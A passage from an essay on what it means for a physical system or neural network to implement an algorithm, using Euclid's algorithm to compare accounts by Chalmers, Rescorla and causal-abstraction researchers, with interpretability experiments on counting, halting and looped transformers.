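The first remainder is 12 in both runs, but the first run computes it after two subtractions and the second after ten. If we match B_1 with y at tick 3, we get 12 for the first input and 18 for the second. If we match it with y at tick 11, we get 12 for the second input but 0 for the first, because the first run has already ended.

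With more ticks in the group, the match still fails on larger inputs. If the last tick in the group is T, then on any input (a, 18) with a larger than 18(T + 1), the machine is still in its first series of subtractions at tick T. A map could recover the remainder by dividing x by y, but then the map would do the division instead of the machine.

The problem occurs even when the inputs are limited in size, since all the numbers in the table are below 200. A machine that takes the same time on every pass would solve it. For numbers below 200, a pass takes at most 199 subtractions and a swap. If the machine waits until each pass has lasted 200 ticks, the state after t passes is always in the registers at tick 200t. It would need 600 ticks for (48, 18) instead of 8. Hardware that takes the same number of ticks for every division achieves the same result with less waiting.

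### Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata

*A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012) gives an older account of implementation that avoids unrolling the loop. It starts from finite-state automata, in which a single label stands for the whole state. A combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) replaces the label with a list of elements, such as the squares of a Turing machine's tape. Each element has finitely many possible values, and a rule determines its next value from the current list and input.

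A physical system implements a CSA if one can divide it into independent parts, one for each element, and map the states of each part to the values of its element. The system must also follow every transition rule, so that being in a state that maps to one list reliably causes it to enter a state that maps to the next. Chalmers thinks each part should normally be a distinct physical region.

These rules relate one state to the next without numbering the steps, so the bits of b correspond to the same parts of the computer on every pass. By this definition, a CSA with 128 elements for the bits of a and b can represent a loop that never ends, as long as the numbers fit in those bits. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that CSAs fit their account, with the elements as variables. But for a loop that reuses its variables, their account seems to require unrolling, because composition otherwise fails.

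A CSA needs an infinite list of elements to represent Euclid's algorithm for all whole numbers, because each element has only finitely many values and the digits of a number must therefore be stored in separate elements. Chalmers allows infinite lists and uses them to redescribe Turing machines. One element holds the internal state of the machine's head, and each of the others holds the symbol on one square and a flag for whether the head is there. Chalmers adds that one must restrict the lists and rules so that they do not encode an infinite amount of information, but gives no details. For Euclid's algorithm, part of the restriction could be to allow only finitely many nonzero digits.

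Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, objects that CSAs are too powerful. Without added restrictions they can "compute" uncomputable functions, and even with them they can perform any computation in a single step. For example, each rule may use the whole list, so a CSA could go from (48, 18) to (6, 0) in one transition, computing the greatest common divisor without running Euclid's algorithm. Brown concludes that CSAs are not a computational model in the usual sense, partly because they do not show algorithms clearly. Ibeling and Icard's requirement that one algorithm compute all the equations would exclude the uncomputable rules, but not the one-step automaton.

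Chalmers considers infinite automata unnecessary in practice, since a tape of 10^200 squares is more than cognitive science or AI will ever need. That is a reason to settle for finite automata, but a computer still doesn't implement an infinite combinatorial-state automaton, because that would require infinitely many separate physical parts.

### Rescorla on idealised models

Rescorla (2016), in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, reaches this conclusion directly. On this account, a physical system implements a computational model exactly if the model accurately describes the system. Rescorla introduces the idea with Euclid's algorithm, in a three-instruction version by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, and then states four conditions for an accurate description:

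- Every state in the model is a possible state of the system.
- Every input in the model is a possible input to the system.
- If the system were in a given state and received a given input, it would move to the state that the model specifies at the next stage of computation.
- Without interference or malfunction, the system starts in the model's initial state, if there is one.

A 64-bit computer fails the first two conditions for Euclid's algorithm on all whole numbers. Rescorla accepts that researchers often model desktop computers as having infinite memory, and compares this to physicists' use of frictionless surfaces. Such a model can be useful, but the computer does not literally realise it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* likewise describes a Turing machine as a model of an idealised device with unlimited time and storage. Rescorla specifies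 what it would take to implement a Turing machine, but leaves open whether any physical machine could do it.

The third condition refers to stages of computation, not clock ticks, so the subtraction machine's uneven timing doesn't matter. But we still need to know when a stage ends, and whether it is a whole pass or one of Knuth's instructions. Rescorla does not try to define this in physical terms. His theory takes the translation of a program into states and transitions as primitive, and that translation depends on how scientists and engineers use the program to describe machines.

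Rescorla treats the location of a variable in the same way. A "memory location" can mean a physical place, or a virtual address whose physical place changes during the run. Rescorla thinks that for most formalisms, including Turing machines, there is no fact about which is meant until someone stipulates it. The choice matters for an alignment because, if the operating system moves b to other memory cells halfway through a run, no fixed group of cells holds b throughout, just as no single tick corresponds to the first remainder for every input.

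Chalmers holds that a system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. Rescorla agrees that this is necessary but denies that it is sufficient. In his example, an architect orders a machine that implements a four-state elevator controller, whose states record the floor and whether the door is open. The engineer delivers a box that never moves and has a red light in place of the floors. The box's states follow the same pattern, but Rescorla says it does not implement the controller because it cannot travel between floors. A constructive abstraction would accept the box, since its maps may translate any state into any value. A finite computer's shortage of values is a problem on both Chalmers's and Rescorla's accounts, because both require at least a match in structure.

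### Limiting the numbers but not the passes

The simplest repair is to claim less: the computer runs Euclid's algorithm on numbers below 2^64. Without intervention, 92 passes are then enough for every input. (The largest neighbouring Fibonacci numbers below 2^64 take 91, and entering the smaller number first adds one.)

The model still needs infinitely many steps, because interventions can prolong a run. For example, holding b at 7 distinguishes the while-loop from a program that always stops after 92 passes. A model with numbers below 2^64 and infinitely many steps is a constructive abstraction if every pass takes the same number of ticks and the computer can run forever. Rescorla's conditions also allow such a model to be literally true.

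Geiger and colleagues define an approximate match by comparing the two models' results over a chosen probability distribution of low-level interventions. Such a match can't show that the computer approximates the program for all numbers, because nobody can enter a number that doesn't fit in the registers. Even a perfect score would show agreement only on the numbers the computer can store.

### One rule for every bound

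A claim about all whole numbers could instead concern a family of computers. For every n, the family would include a computer with n-bit registers, a model with numbers below 2^n, and an alignment between the two. A single rule should generate the computer, model and alignment from n, and only the registers and the circuits that handle their digits should grow, in a regular way. Otherwise each computer might divide by a different method, and some might look up remainders in a stored table, which would need 2^(2n) entries for n-bit numbers.

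Lorenz and Tull define a stronger form of constructive abstraction that suits this requirement. Each high-level equation must correspond to a particular arrangement of low-level equations, in addition to the usual agreement about interventions. If all passes through the loop take the same time, the equation for each pass could correspond to the same sequence of circuit operations.

This repair relies on a family of computers, but an implementation claim is about one computer. The 64-bit computer belongs to the family just described, but also to a family that switches to a different program from 65 bits on. Nothing inside the computer determines which of these families is the relevant one. A uniform family therefore supports a claim about a design, and the designer's plans have to connect that design to the machine.

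### What the machine would do with more memory

The connection might lie in what the machine itself would do if it had more memory. Suppose one program stores a and b in fixed 64-bit registers. Another stores each number as a list of digits of any length and reports an error when memory is full. Extra memory would make no difference to the first program, but it would let the second handle larger numbers. The two computers running these programs might give the same answers on every input they can currently accept, but this difference seems a good reason to say that only the second computer runs the unbounded program.

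A causal model can represent this difference if the amount of memory is a variable, M. The low-level model then has infinitely many possible memory cells, of which only the first M exist, much as the radar model has a position for every possible aircraft. For any input, setting M high enough gives the right run. Choosing M is easy for Euclid's algorithm because the remainders are never longer than the inputs. For programs in general, no algorithm can compute how much memory a run will need.

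This model still doesn't give a constructive abstraction. The program has no variable that corresponds to M, so M belongs to the leftover group. The alignment therefore includes interventions that end in an error because they enter a hundred-digit number without adding memory. An exact transformation can avoid this by including only interventions that set each input together with a large enough M.

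Rescorla's first condition requires every state of the model to be a possible state of the system. Whether a computer meets this condition also depends on whether installing more memory would make it a different system. If it would still be the same system, a hundred-digit value of the variable a is a possible state of it. Otherwise, the original computer fails the condition, however well its program would use the extra memory.

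### Variables defined by events

Programmers usually inspect or change a program's variables at breakpoints, which pause the program when it reaches a chosen line, rather than at particular clock ticks. One can define the variables of the unrolled loop in the same way, with B_k as the value of y at the k-th return to the start of the loop. The subtraction machine makes these returns at ticks 3, 5 and 8 for (48, 18), and at ticks 11, 13 and 16 for (192, 18), but B_1, B_2 and B_3 are 12, 6 and 0 in both runs.

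An alignment cannot contain such variables, because it assigns ticks to groups before the run begins. A plain exact transformation can, as long as the interventions also refer to events. Interventions at fixed ticks cause trouble even when the input is fixed. On (48, 18), tick 8 is the third return. But if someone sets y to 30 at tick 3, the machine goes through these states:

(18, 30), (30, 18), (12, 18), (18, 12), (6, 12), (12, 6)

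The last of these comes at tick 8, which is now the fourth return. "Set y to 5 at tick 8" therefore translates to setting B_3 when applied alone, but to setting B_4 when combined with the earlier intervention. Geiger and colleagues rule this out by requiring that adding to a low-level intervention never removes anything from its translation.

Breakpoints do not have this defect. Breakpoints for two different returns can be set in either order with the same result, and a second breakpoint for the same return overrides the first. Geiger and colleagues use these two properties to characterise the operations that behave like ordinary interventions. Their general operations on equations can express a breakpoint, but each operation may change the equations of only finitely many variables. Changing finitely many is enough if the numbers are below 2^64, because the k-th return then has a latest possible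 tick.

With these definitions, the unrolled loop on numbers below 2^64 is an exact transformation of the subtraction machine for all single-step interventions on a and b. The machine needs a halting flag, and every tick after it halts has to count as another return so that the later variables have values. The machine doesn't need to wait between passes. Defining variables by events therefore solves the timing problem, but not the shortage of values.

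### Exact transformations without an alignment

Some exact transformations do not come from an alignment. The definition allows all whole numbers to be matched by a transformation of this kind, but it is far too permissive.

Suppose a machine has one bit, which starts at 0 and keeps its value from each tick to the next. The infinite model of Euclid's algorithm has countably many finite interventions, including all choices of input, so we can number them 0, 1, 2 and so on. We match intervention n with setting the bit to 1 at tick n and back to 0 at tick n + 1, so that the bit is 1 only at tick n. We define τ to translate this history of the bit into the complete run of Euclid's algorithm under intervention n. The other histories can stand for the assignments that no run produces, and there are enough histories to cover all of these assignments.

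Intervening on the bit and then translating now always gives the same result as translating and then intervening, so the pair of maps is an exact transformation. By this standard, one bit and a clock count as running Euclid's algorithm on all whole numbers. Defining the map for the subtraction machine only requires identifying the returns to the start of the loop and reading two registers, but writing down the map for the single bit requires running Euclid's algorithm first.

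## Can these models tell a system that runs the loop from one that only gives the same answers?

The claim that a machine runs Euclid's algorithm is informative only if some machines do not run it. Putnam's objection about rocks was that early accounts of implementation ruled out almost nothing. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes the precise version of his claim, that every ordinary open physical system goes through any number of steps of any finite automaton without inputs or outputs, during any period one chooses. The philosopher John Searle similarly held that any sufficiently complex object runs any program under some description.

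A rock's physical state changes slightly from moment to moment, so we can label its states at four successive moments (48, 18), (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 0). Under these labels, the rock has gone through Euclid's algorithm. But the labels cover only one run, and nothing about the rock determines what would have happened if b, the second number, had been 7 instead of 12 after the first pass.

If implementation requires the right answers to such "what if" questions, two systems can do exactly the same things during a run and still compute different things. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* reports Fekete and Edelman's worry that anyone who says experience depends on what a system could have done must explain how. The worry has less force for programs, since someone who says that a machine runs a while-loop already means that it would have run longer with other values.

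Geiger, Harding and Icard build these questions into their account by requiring the program's model to be a causal abstraction of the system's model. But the formal correspondence they cite between programs and causal models applies only to programs that never rewrite a variable. Each tape square therefore needs a separate variable for each step, and a test has to change b at a particular step.

### Three devices that agree on every input

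Suppose three devices compute greatest common divisors for all pairs of numbers below 100 with a ≥ b:

- The loop device has one division circuit and reuses it until b is 0.
- The unrolled device has nine division circuits in a row, which are enough for these inputs.
- The table device stores the complete run for each of the 5,050 possible inputs. It looks up the run for its input and copies the stored pairs into registers a and b, one pair per pass.

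If nobody interferes, all three show the same numbers in the same order. They differ under interventions:

| Input and intervention | Loop device | Unrolled device | Table device |
|---|---|---|---|
| (48, 18), set b to 7 after pass 1 | 1, after 5 passes | 1, after 5 passes | 6, after 3 passes |
| (89, 55), set b to 3 after pass 8 | 1, after 11 passes | 3, after 9 passes | 1, after 9 passes |
| (48, 18), hold b at 7 from the start | never halts | 7, after 9 passes | 1, after 3 passes |

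In the first row, the table device overwrites the 7 with the next stored pair, so the change has no effect on its answer. The intervention in the second row lengthens the run beyond nine passes, which exposes the unrolled device. The table device still gives the right answer there, but only because 89 and 55 also have no common divisor above 1. An experimenter who counted the passes would notice that the table device stopped too early.

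Interpretability researchers could easily mistake the unrolled device for a system that runs the loop, because interchange interventions can set b only to values it takes at the same step on some other input. For inputs below 100, b can be at most 49 after the first pass, 32 after the second, and 1 after the eighth. These values are so small that no interchange intervention on a or b at a single step can make a run last longer than nine passes. The unrolled device would therefore get a perfect score on all such tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that researchers also usually estimate the score from a random sample of inputs, since trying them all is often impractical.

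### What each kind of model can detect

The infinite unrolled model predicts every result in the loop device's column, so comparing the other two devices with this model shows how they differ. The unrolled device has no part that corresponds to B_10. In the table device, register b doesn't affect later steps, so it cannot correspond to B_1. The table device also keeps the original inputs in memory to find its place in the table, but they cannot correspond to both A_1 and B_1, because each of these depends on both inputs and an alignment needs a separate group of variables for each.

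A GSEM can represent the same differences if it includes a variable for each step. With only the inputs and the answer as variables, all three devices have the same GSEM. Even a GSEM with the step variables fits a device that it arguably should exclude. This device is a table that lists how the run would continue for every input and every combination of changes to b during the first nine passes. It would need about 5 × 10^21 entries, so nobody could build it, but it would agree with the loop on every change it covers. A GSEM contains only outcomes, so it cannot exclude the table.

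Constructive abstraction also compares only outcomes, so the infinite model counts as an abstraction of this device, up to the last pass in the table. Lorenz and Tull's stricter condition matches each equation of the program with a particular arrangement of low-level equations. It would probably exclude the device, because the loop computes each new pair from the current pair alone, while the giant table needs a record of all earlier changes.

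In simulation models, interventions last for the whole run and only the final values count. Holding b at 7 still distinguishes the loop device from the table device, because the loop device never halts while the table device returns 1. That result refutes the claim that the table device runs the loop.

A program with a larger table can pass this test too. Each of a, b and r is either free or held at one of 100 values, which gives about a million interventions and, with 5,050 inputs, about five billion cases. That is few enough to store, so a program that looks up which intervention someone has made, like the one described earlier, could match Euclid's algorithm in every case. A simulation model therefore cannot distinguish the two programs by their results, although their code is entirely different.

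In a probabilistic program, random faults can also provide evidence, without an experimenter. Suppose a memory fault changes b with probability 1% on each pass. The chance of at least one fault is about 3% on (48, 18), which takes three passes, and about 6% on (21, 13), which takes six. Some of these faults will change the loop device's answer, so it should make more mistakes on longer runs. The table device replaces the faulty value on the next pass and keeps giving the right answer. But someone could add random errors to the table at the same rates. Both devices would then have the same distribution of answers for every input, and only a model with variables for the individual steps could distinguish them.

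### Recoding the table as a loop

So far we have matched the program's variables with physical parts of the device. Geiger, Harding and Icard also allow a translation, or one-to-one recoding of the low-level variables, before this matching. They call the result abstraction-under-translation, and it is always relative to a chosen class of translations.

This extra freedom exists because neural networks usually spread information over many units. One experiment used the logic circuit's task, which is to decide whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. Geiger and other co-authors found no direct constructive abstraction in a trained network, but found one after rotating its activation space.

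Geiger, Harding and Icard give an example that tests how far this freedom should go. A circuit computes D1, which is 1 if the first pair matches, and D2, which is the final answer computed directly from all four inputs. It never computes whether the second pair matches. But we can define B1 as D1, and B2 as 1 exactly when D1 equals D2, which turns this circuit into the original one. To set B1 to 0, we have to fix D1 at 0 and also rewire D2 so that it is 1 exactly when the second pair differs. (The paper has D1 fixed at 1, which does not fit its own translation.)

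The table device can be recoded too. It keeps its inputs, x and y, in memory. Dividing x by y gives a quotient q and a remainder, which together with y determine x. We can therefore describe the memory after the first pass by A_1 = y, B_1 = the remainder, and q. On the input (48, 18), these are 18, 12 and 2.

To set B_1 to 7 in this description, we keep A_1 = 18 and q = 2 and solve for x, which gives 2 × 18 + 7 = 43. The memory then contains (43, 18), and the table device continues with the stored run for that pair, which goes through (18, 7), (7, 4), (4, 3) and (3, 1) to (1, 0). The loop device goes through the same pairs when someone sets b to 7 after the first pass.

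The same method works for later passes if we keep all the quotients up to that point. For example, setting b to 5 after the third pass changes the memory to (63, 23), whose run reaches (6, 5) after three passes. The method fails when the new b is at least as large as a, because no stored run fits, and when the change leads to numbers outside the table. Spare memory could encode these cases.

In the recoded description, the table device obeys the equations of the loop wherever the code applies, and it responds correctly to interventions that lengthen the run. Yet its memory doesn't change from one pass to the next, so the translation is doing the division. The stricter condition of Lorenz and Tull does not exclude the table device, because every recoded step already follows the right equation. To exclude it, one has to restrict the translation.

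### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general result of this kind. If arbitrary translations are allowed, any algorithm is an abstraction of any neural network under five assumptions:

1. There are at most countably many inputs.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
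4. The network is large enough, and suitably ordered, to fit the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers only interventions that set variables to values some input can produce, including values that arise after other such interventions. The second assumption means the input is recoverable from any layer, so a translation can use that input to compute whatever the algorithm would have computed. The third assumption lets the translation choose activations that produce the required output after an intervention.

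Sutter and colleagues trained maps of different complexity to see whether such translations can be found in practice. The first task was again to compare two pairs of objects, using a network with three layers of 16 units. With linear maps, the network's match with the expected algorithm became much worse in the third layer, as in earlier experiments, but with non-linear maps it was nearly perfect in every layer. Even for networks with random weights, the most complex map gave agreement on more than 80% of interchange interventions.

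The second experiment used Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Each model received a sentence in which one person gives something to another, and had to name the recipient. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned an algorithm for it with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect for models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave almost perfect agreement throughout training. The scores of linear maps followed the model's performance more closely.

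Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but reply that the translations it requires are complicated and hard to find, and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. In the main experiments, this is true only of an algorithm that copies the first object, for which agreement stayed around 50%. The non-linear maps learned the other alignments well. A different experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports the reply better, because the learned map gave poor results when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training.

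### Prediction as the further requirement

In response to the theorem, Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept abstraction under any translation, rather than only a fixed class of translations, as a minimal definition of implementation, because such an abstraction shows how to control the system in the program's terms. They distinguish implementation from explanation. Researchers see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, want to know how it will behave after further training, and often cannot say exactly what the task includes. A good explanation should therefore predict what happens in new cases, which a translation fitted to the old cases may not do.

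By this standard, the loop is a poor explanation of the table device. If both devices have room for larger numbers, the claim that they run Euclid's algorithm predicts that they will return 1 for (144, 89) after ten passes. The loop device does, but the table has no entry for this input. The quotient-and-remainder translation can describe every stored run, but it doesn't help us predict this failure.

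The standard does not help if both devices' registers stop at 99, because there are no further inputs to predict. We could still compare how the devices respond to physical damage or changes to their circuits. This comparison requires a model of the hardware as well as the program, and its result depends on which changes we care about. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this dependence and expect the right restrictions on translations to vary with the system and the task.

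Restricting translations to linear maps would exclude the recoding of the table, because a remainder is not a linear function of the two inputs, but it would not exclude every misleading match. *Parasite Features* proves that a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that reflects a property of the input and one that changes the output. Under stricter conditions, even a rotation can do this. The result looks like a variable that passes information from the input to the output, although the network never uses that connection.

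One of its experiments concerns carrying in two-digit addition. Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64 to get 91, which involves carrying a 1. Replacing the carry with the value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change the answer to 81. Rotations alone did not find a suitable carry variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two dimensions did. However, removing those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The model can apparently add almost as well without the supposed carry, although networks sometimes compensate for missing parts.

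This suggests an extra test for the loop. If we remove register b, the loop device stops working, while the table device can still read its answer from memory. The test works only if we remove the parts that the proposed alignment uses. Under the quotient-and-remainder recoding, those parts include the stored inputs, which the table device also needs. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that agreement under interventions does not by itself determine where in the low-level system each variable is represented. An implementation claim should specify both the alignment and the translation, so that others can check what each contributes.

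### Neural networks that count down to a stop

Trained networks also reach the same answers by different methods. *Learning the greatest common divisor* (2023) finds that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, can correctly predict more than 90 of the first 100 greatest common divisors. They learn a sieve that is unrelated to Euclid's algorithm. Whenever a transformer learns a new divisor, it splits its existing classes into multiples and non-multiples of that divisor, and it predicts the smallest and most common member of each class.

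A counting task allows a more direct comparison with a loop. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) uses a task in which a network reads between 1 and 20 tokens, then a trigger, and has to produce the same number of response tokens before an end token. One program for this task keeps a single count, adding 1 for each token it reads, subtracting 1 for each response, and stopping at 0. If someone changes the count from 2 to 5 during the response phase, the program should produce three more tokens than it otherwise would.

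Grant and colleagues looked for this count by swapping parts of a network's activity between runs. They found it in recurrent networks, which update one stored state at every step, though the match depended on the architecture and task details and was sometimes only approximate. Shallow transformers also reached over 99% accuracy, but they recomputed the total at every step from all the tokens so far, counting each input as +1 and each response as −1. Both kinds of network stop at the right time, but only the recurrent ones store a count that one can change to make the run longer or shorter.

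Dräger (2026), in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, changed when recurrent networks stop by altering their state. Each network read eight symbols and an instruction to copy them two, three or four times, then produced the copies and an end token. Dräger fitted a map that changes the network's state between two copies to resemble a state with one fewer copy left to produce. With the network itself unchanged, this made it stop one copy early and give the complete correct output for 94.4% of new sequences. Adding only an average change to the state produced the same result for 72.8%. With a map trained on mismatched sequences, the network never gave a complete correct output.

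In simpler linear models, Dräger could also lengthen the run. Adding a suitable multiple of one fixed direction to the state changed three copies into one, two, four or five. Across the five models, the complete output was correct for between 91.1% and 97.4% of sequences, compared with at most 0.1% for random directions. Five copies was more than any training example required. The intervention failed for six copies, whereas a program that counts down would have produced all six.

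These results are good evidence that a variable controls when the network stops, but they don't show which loop the variable belongs to. Every sequence had eight symbols, so a network that counts the remaining copies and its position within each copy behaves just like one that counts down the total symbols remaining. Dräger notes that varying the sequence length would distinguish the two.

### Networks that repeat the same layers

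A looped transformer applies the same group of layers several times, so it is a natural candidate for running a loop. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained networks to start at one of 16 nodes in a cycle and follow a given number of links. They compared a four-layer block repeated eight times with a network of 32 separate layers. At one learning rate, the looped network solved the task in all five training runs and the other network in none. At a lower rate, the looped network solved it in all five runs and the other network in four.

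Even when both networks gave the right answers, their intermediate steps looked different. In the looped network, the nodes along the path became readable one after another as the block repeated. In the other network, trained at the lower rate, almost none became readable before layer 25.

Sesodia and colleagues then copied part of the network's state from a run with a different starting node but the same links. In two of three looped networks, the answer always changed to the other run's answer when they copied the state after the second repetition or later. In the third, this happened from the sixth repetition on. But the copied state would also have this effect if it contained only the other run's starting node or final answer.

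A stricter test copies the state from one run into another run with different links. If the state represents the current node and the network follows one link at a time, the second run should continue from the copied node along its own links. Only one of five networks with eight repetitions did this, and none of those with sixteen did. The evidence that these networks run the loop step by step is therefore weaker than their readable intermediate nodes suggest.

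All of these networks ran a fixed number of repetitions, so the input did not affect when they halted. Those with more repetitions than they needed finished the path early and moved no further, much like a latched program. Those with fewer repetitions than the path had links followed several links in one repetition. Sesodia and colleagues did not test whether extra repetitions would let such a network follow a longer path. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) trained looped transformers on a similar task with eight links and found that these models could reach the same node through different sequences of intermediate predictions.

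Researchers could check the tests themselves on networks whose program is known in advance. *Sutra* (2026) describes a compiler that turns loops with data-dependent halting into recurrent networks. The network checks the halting condition at each step, and its state stops changing once the condition is met. The compiler sets no limit on the number of steps. Researchers could compile Euclid's algorithm and a lookup table, then see whether their methods find b in the first network but not in the second.
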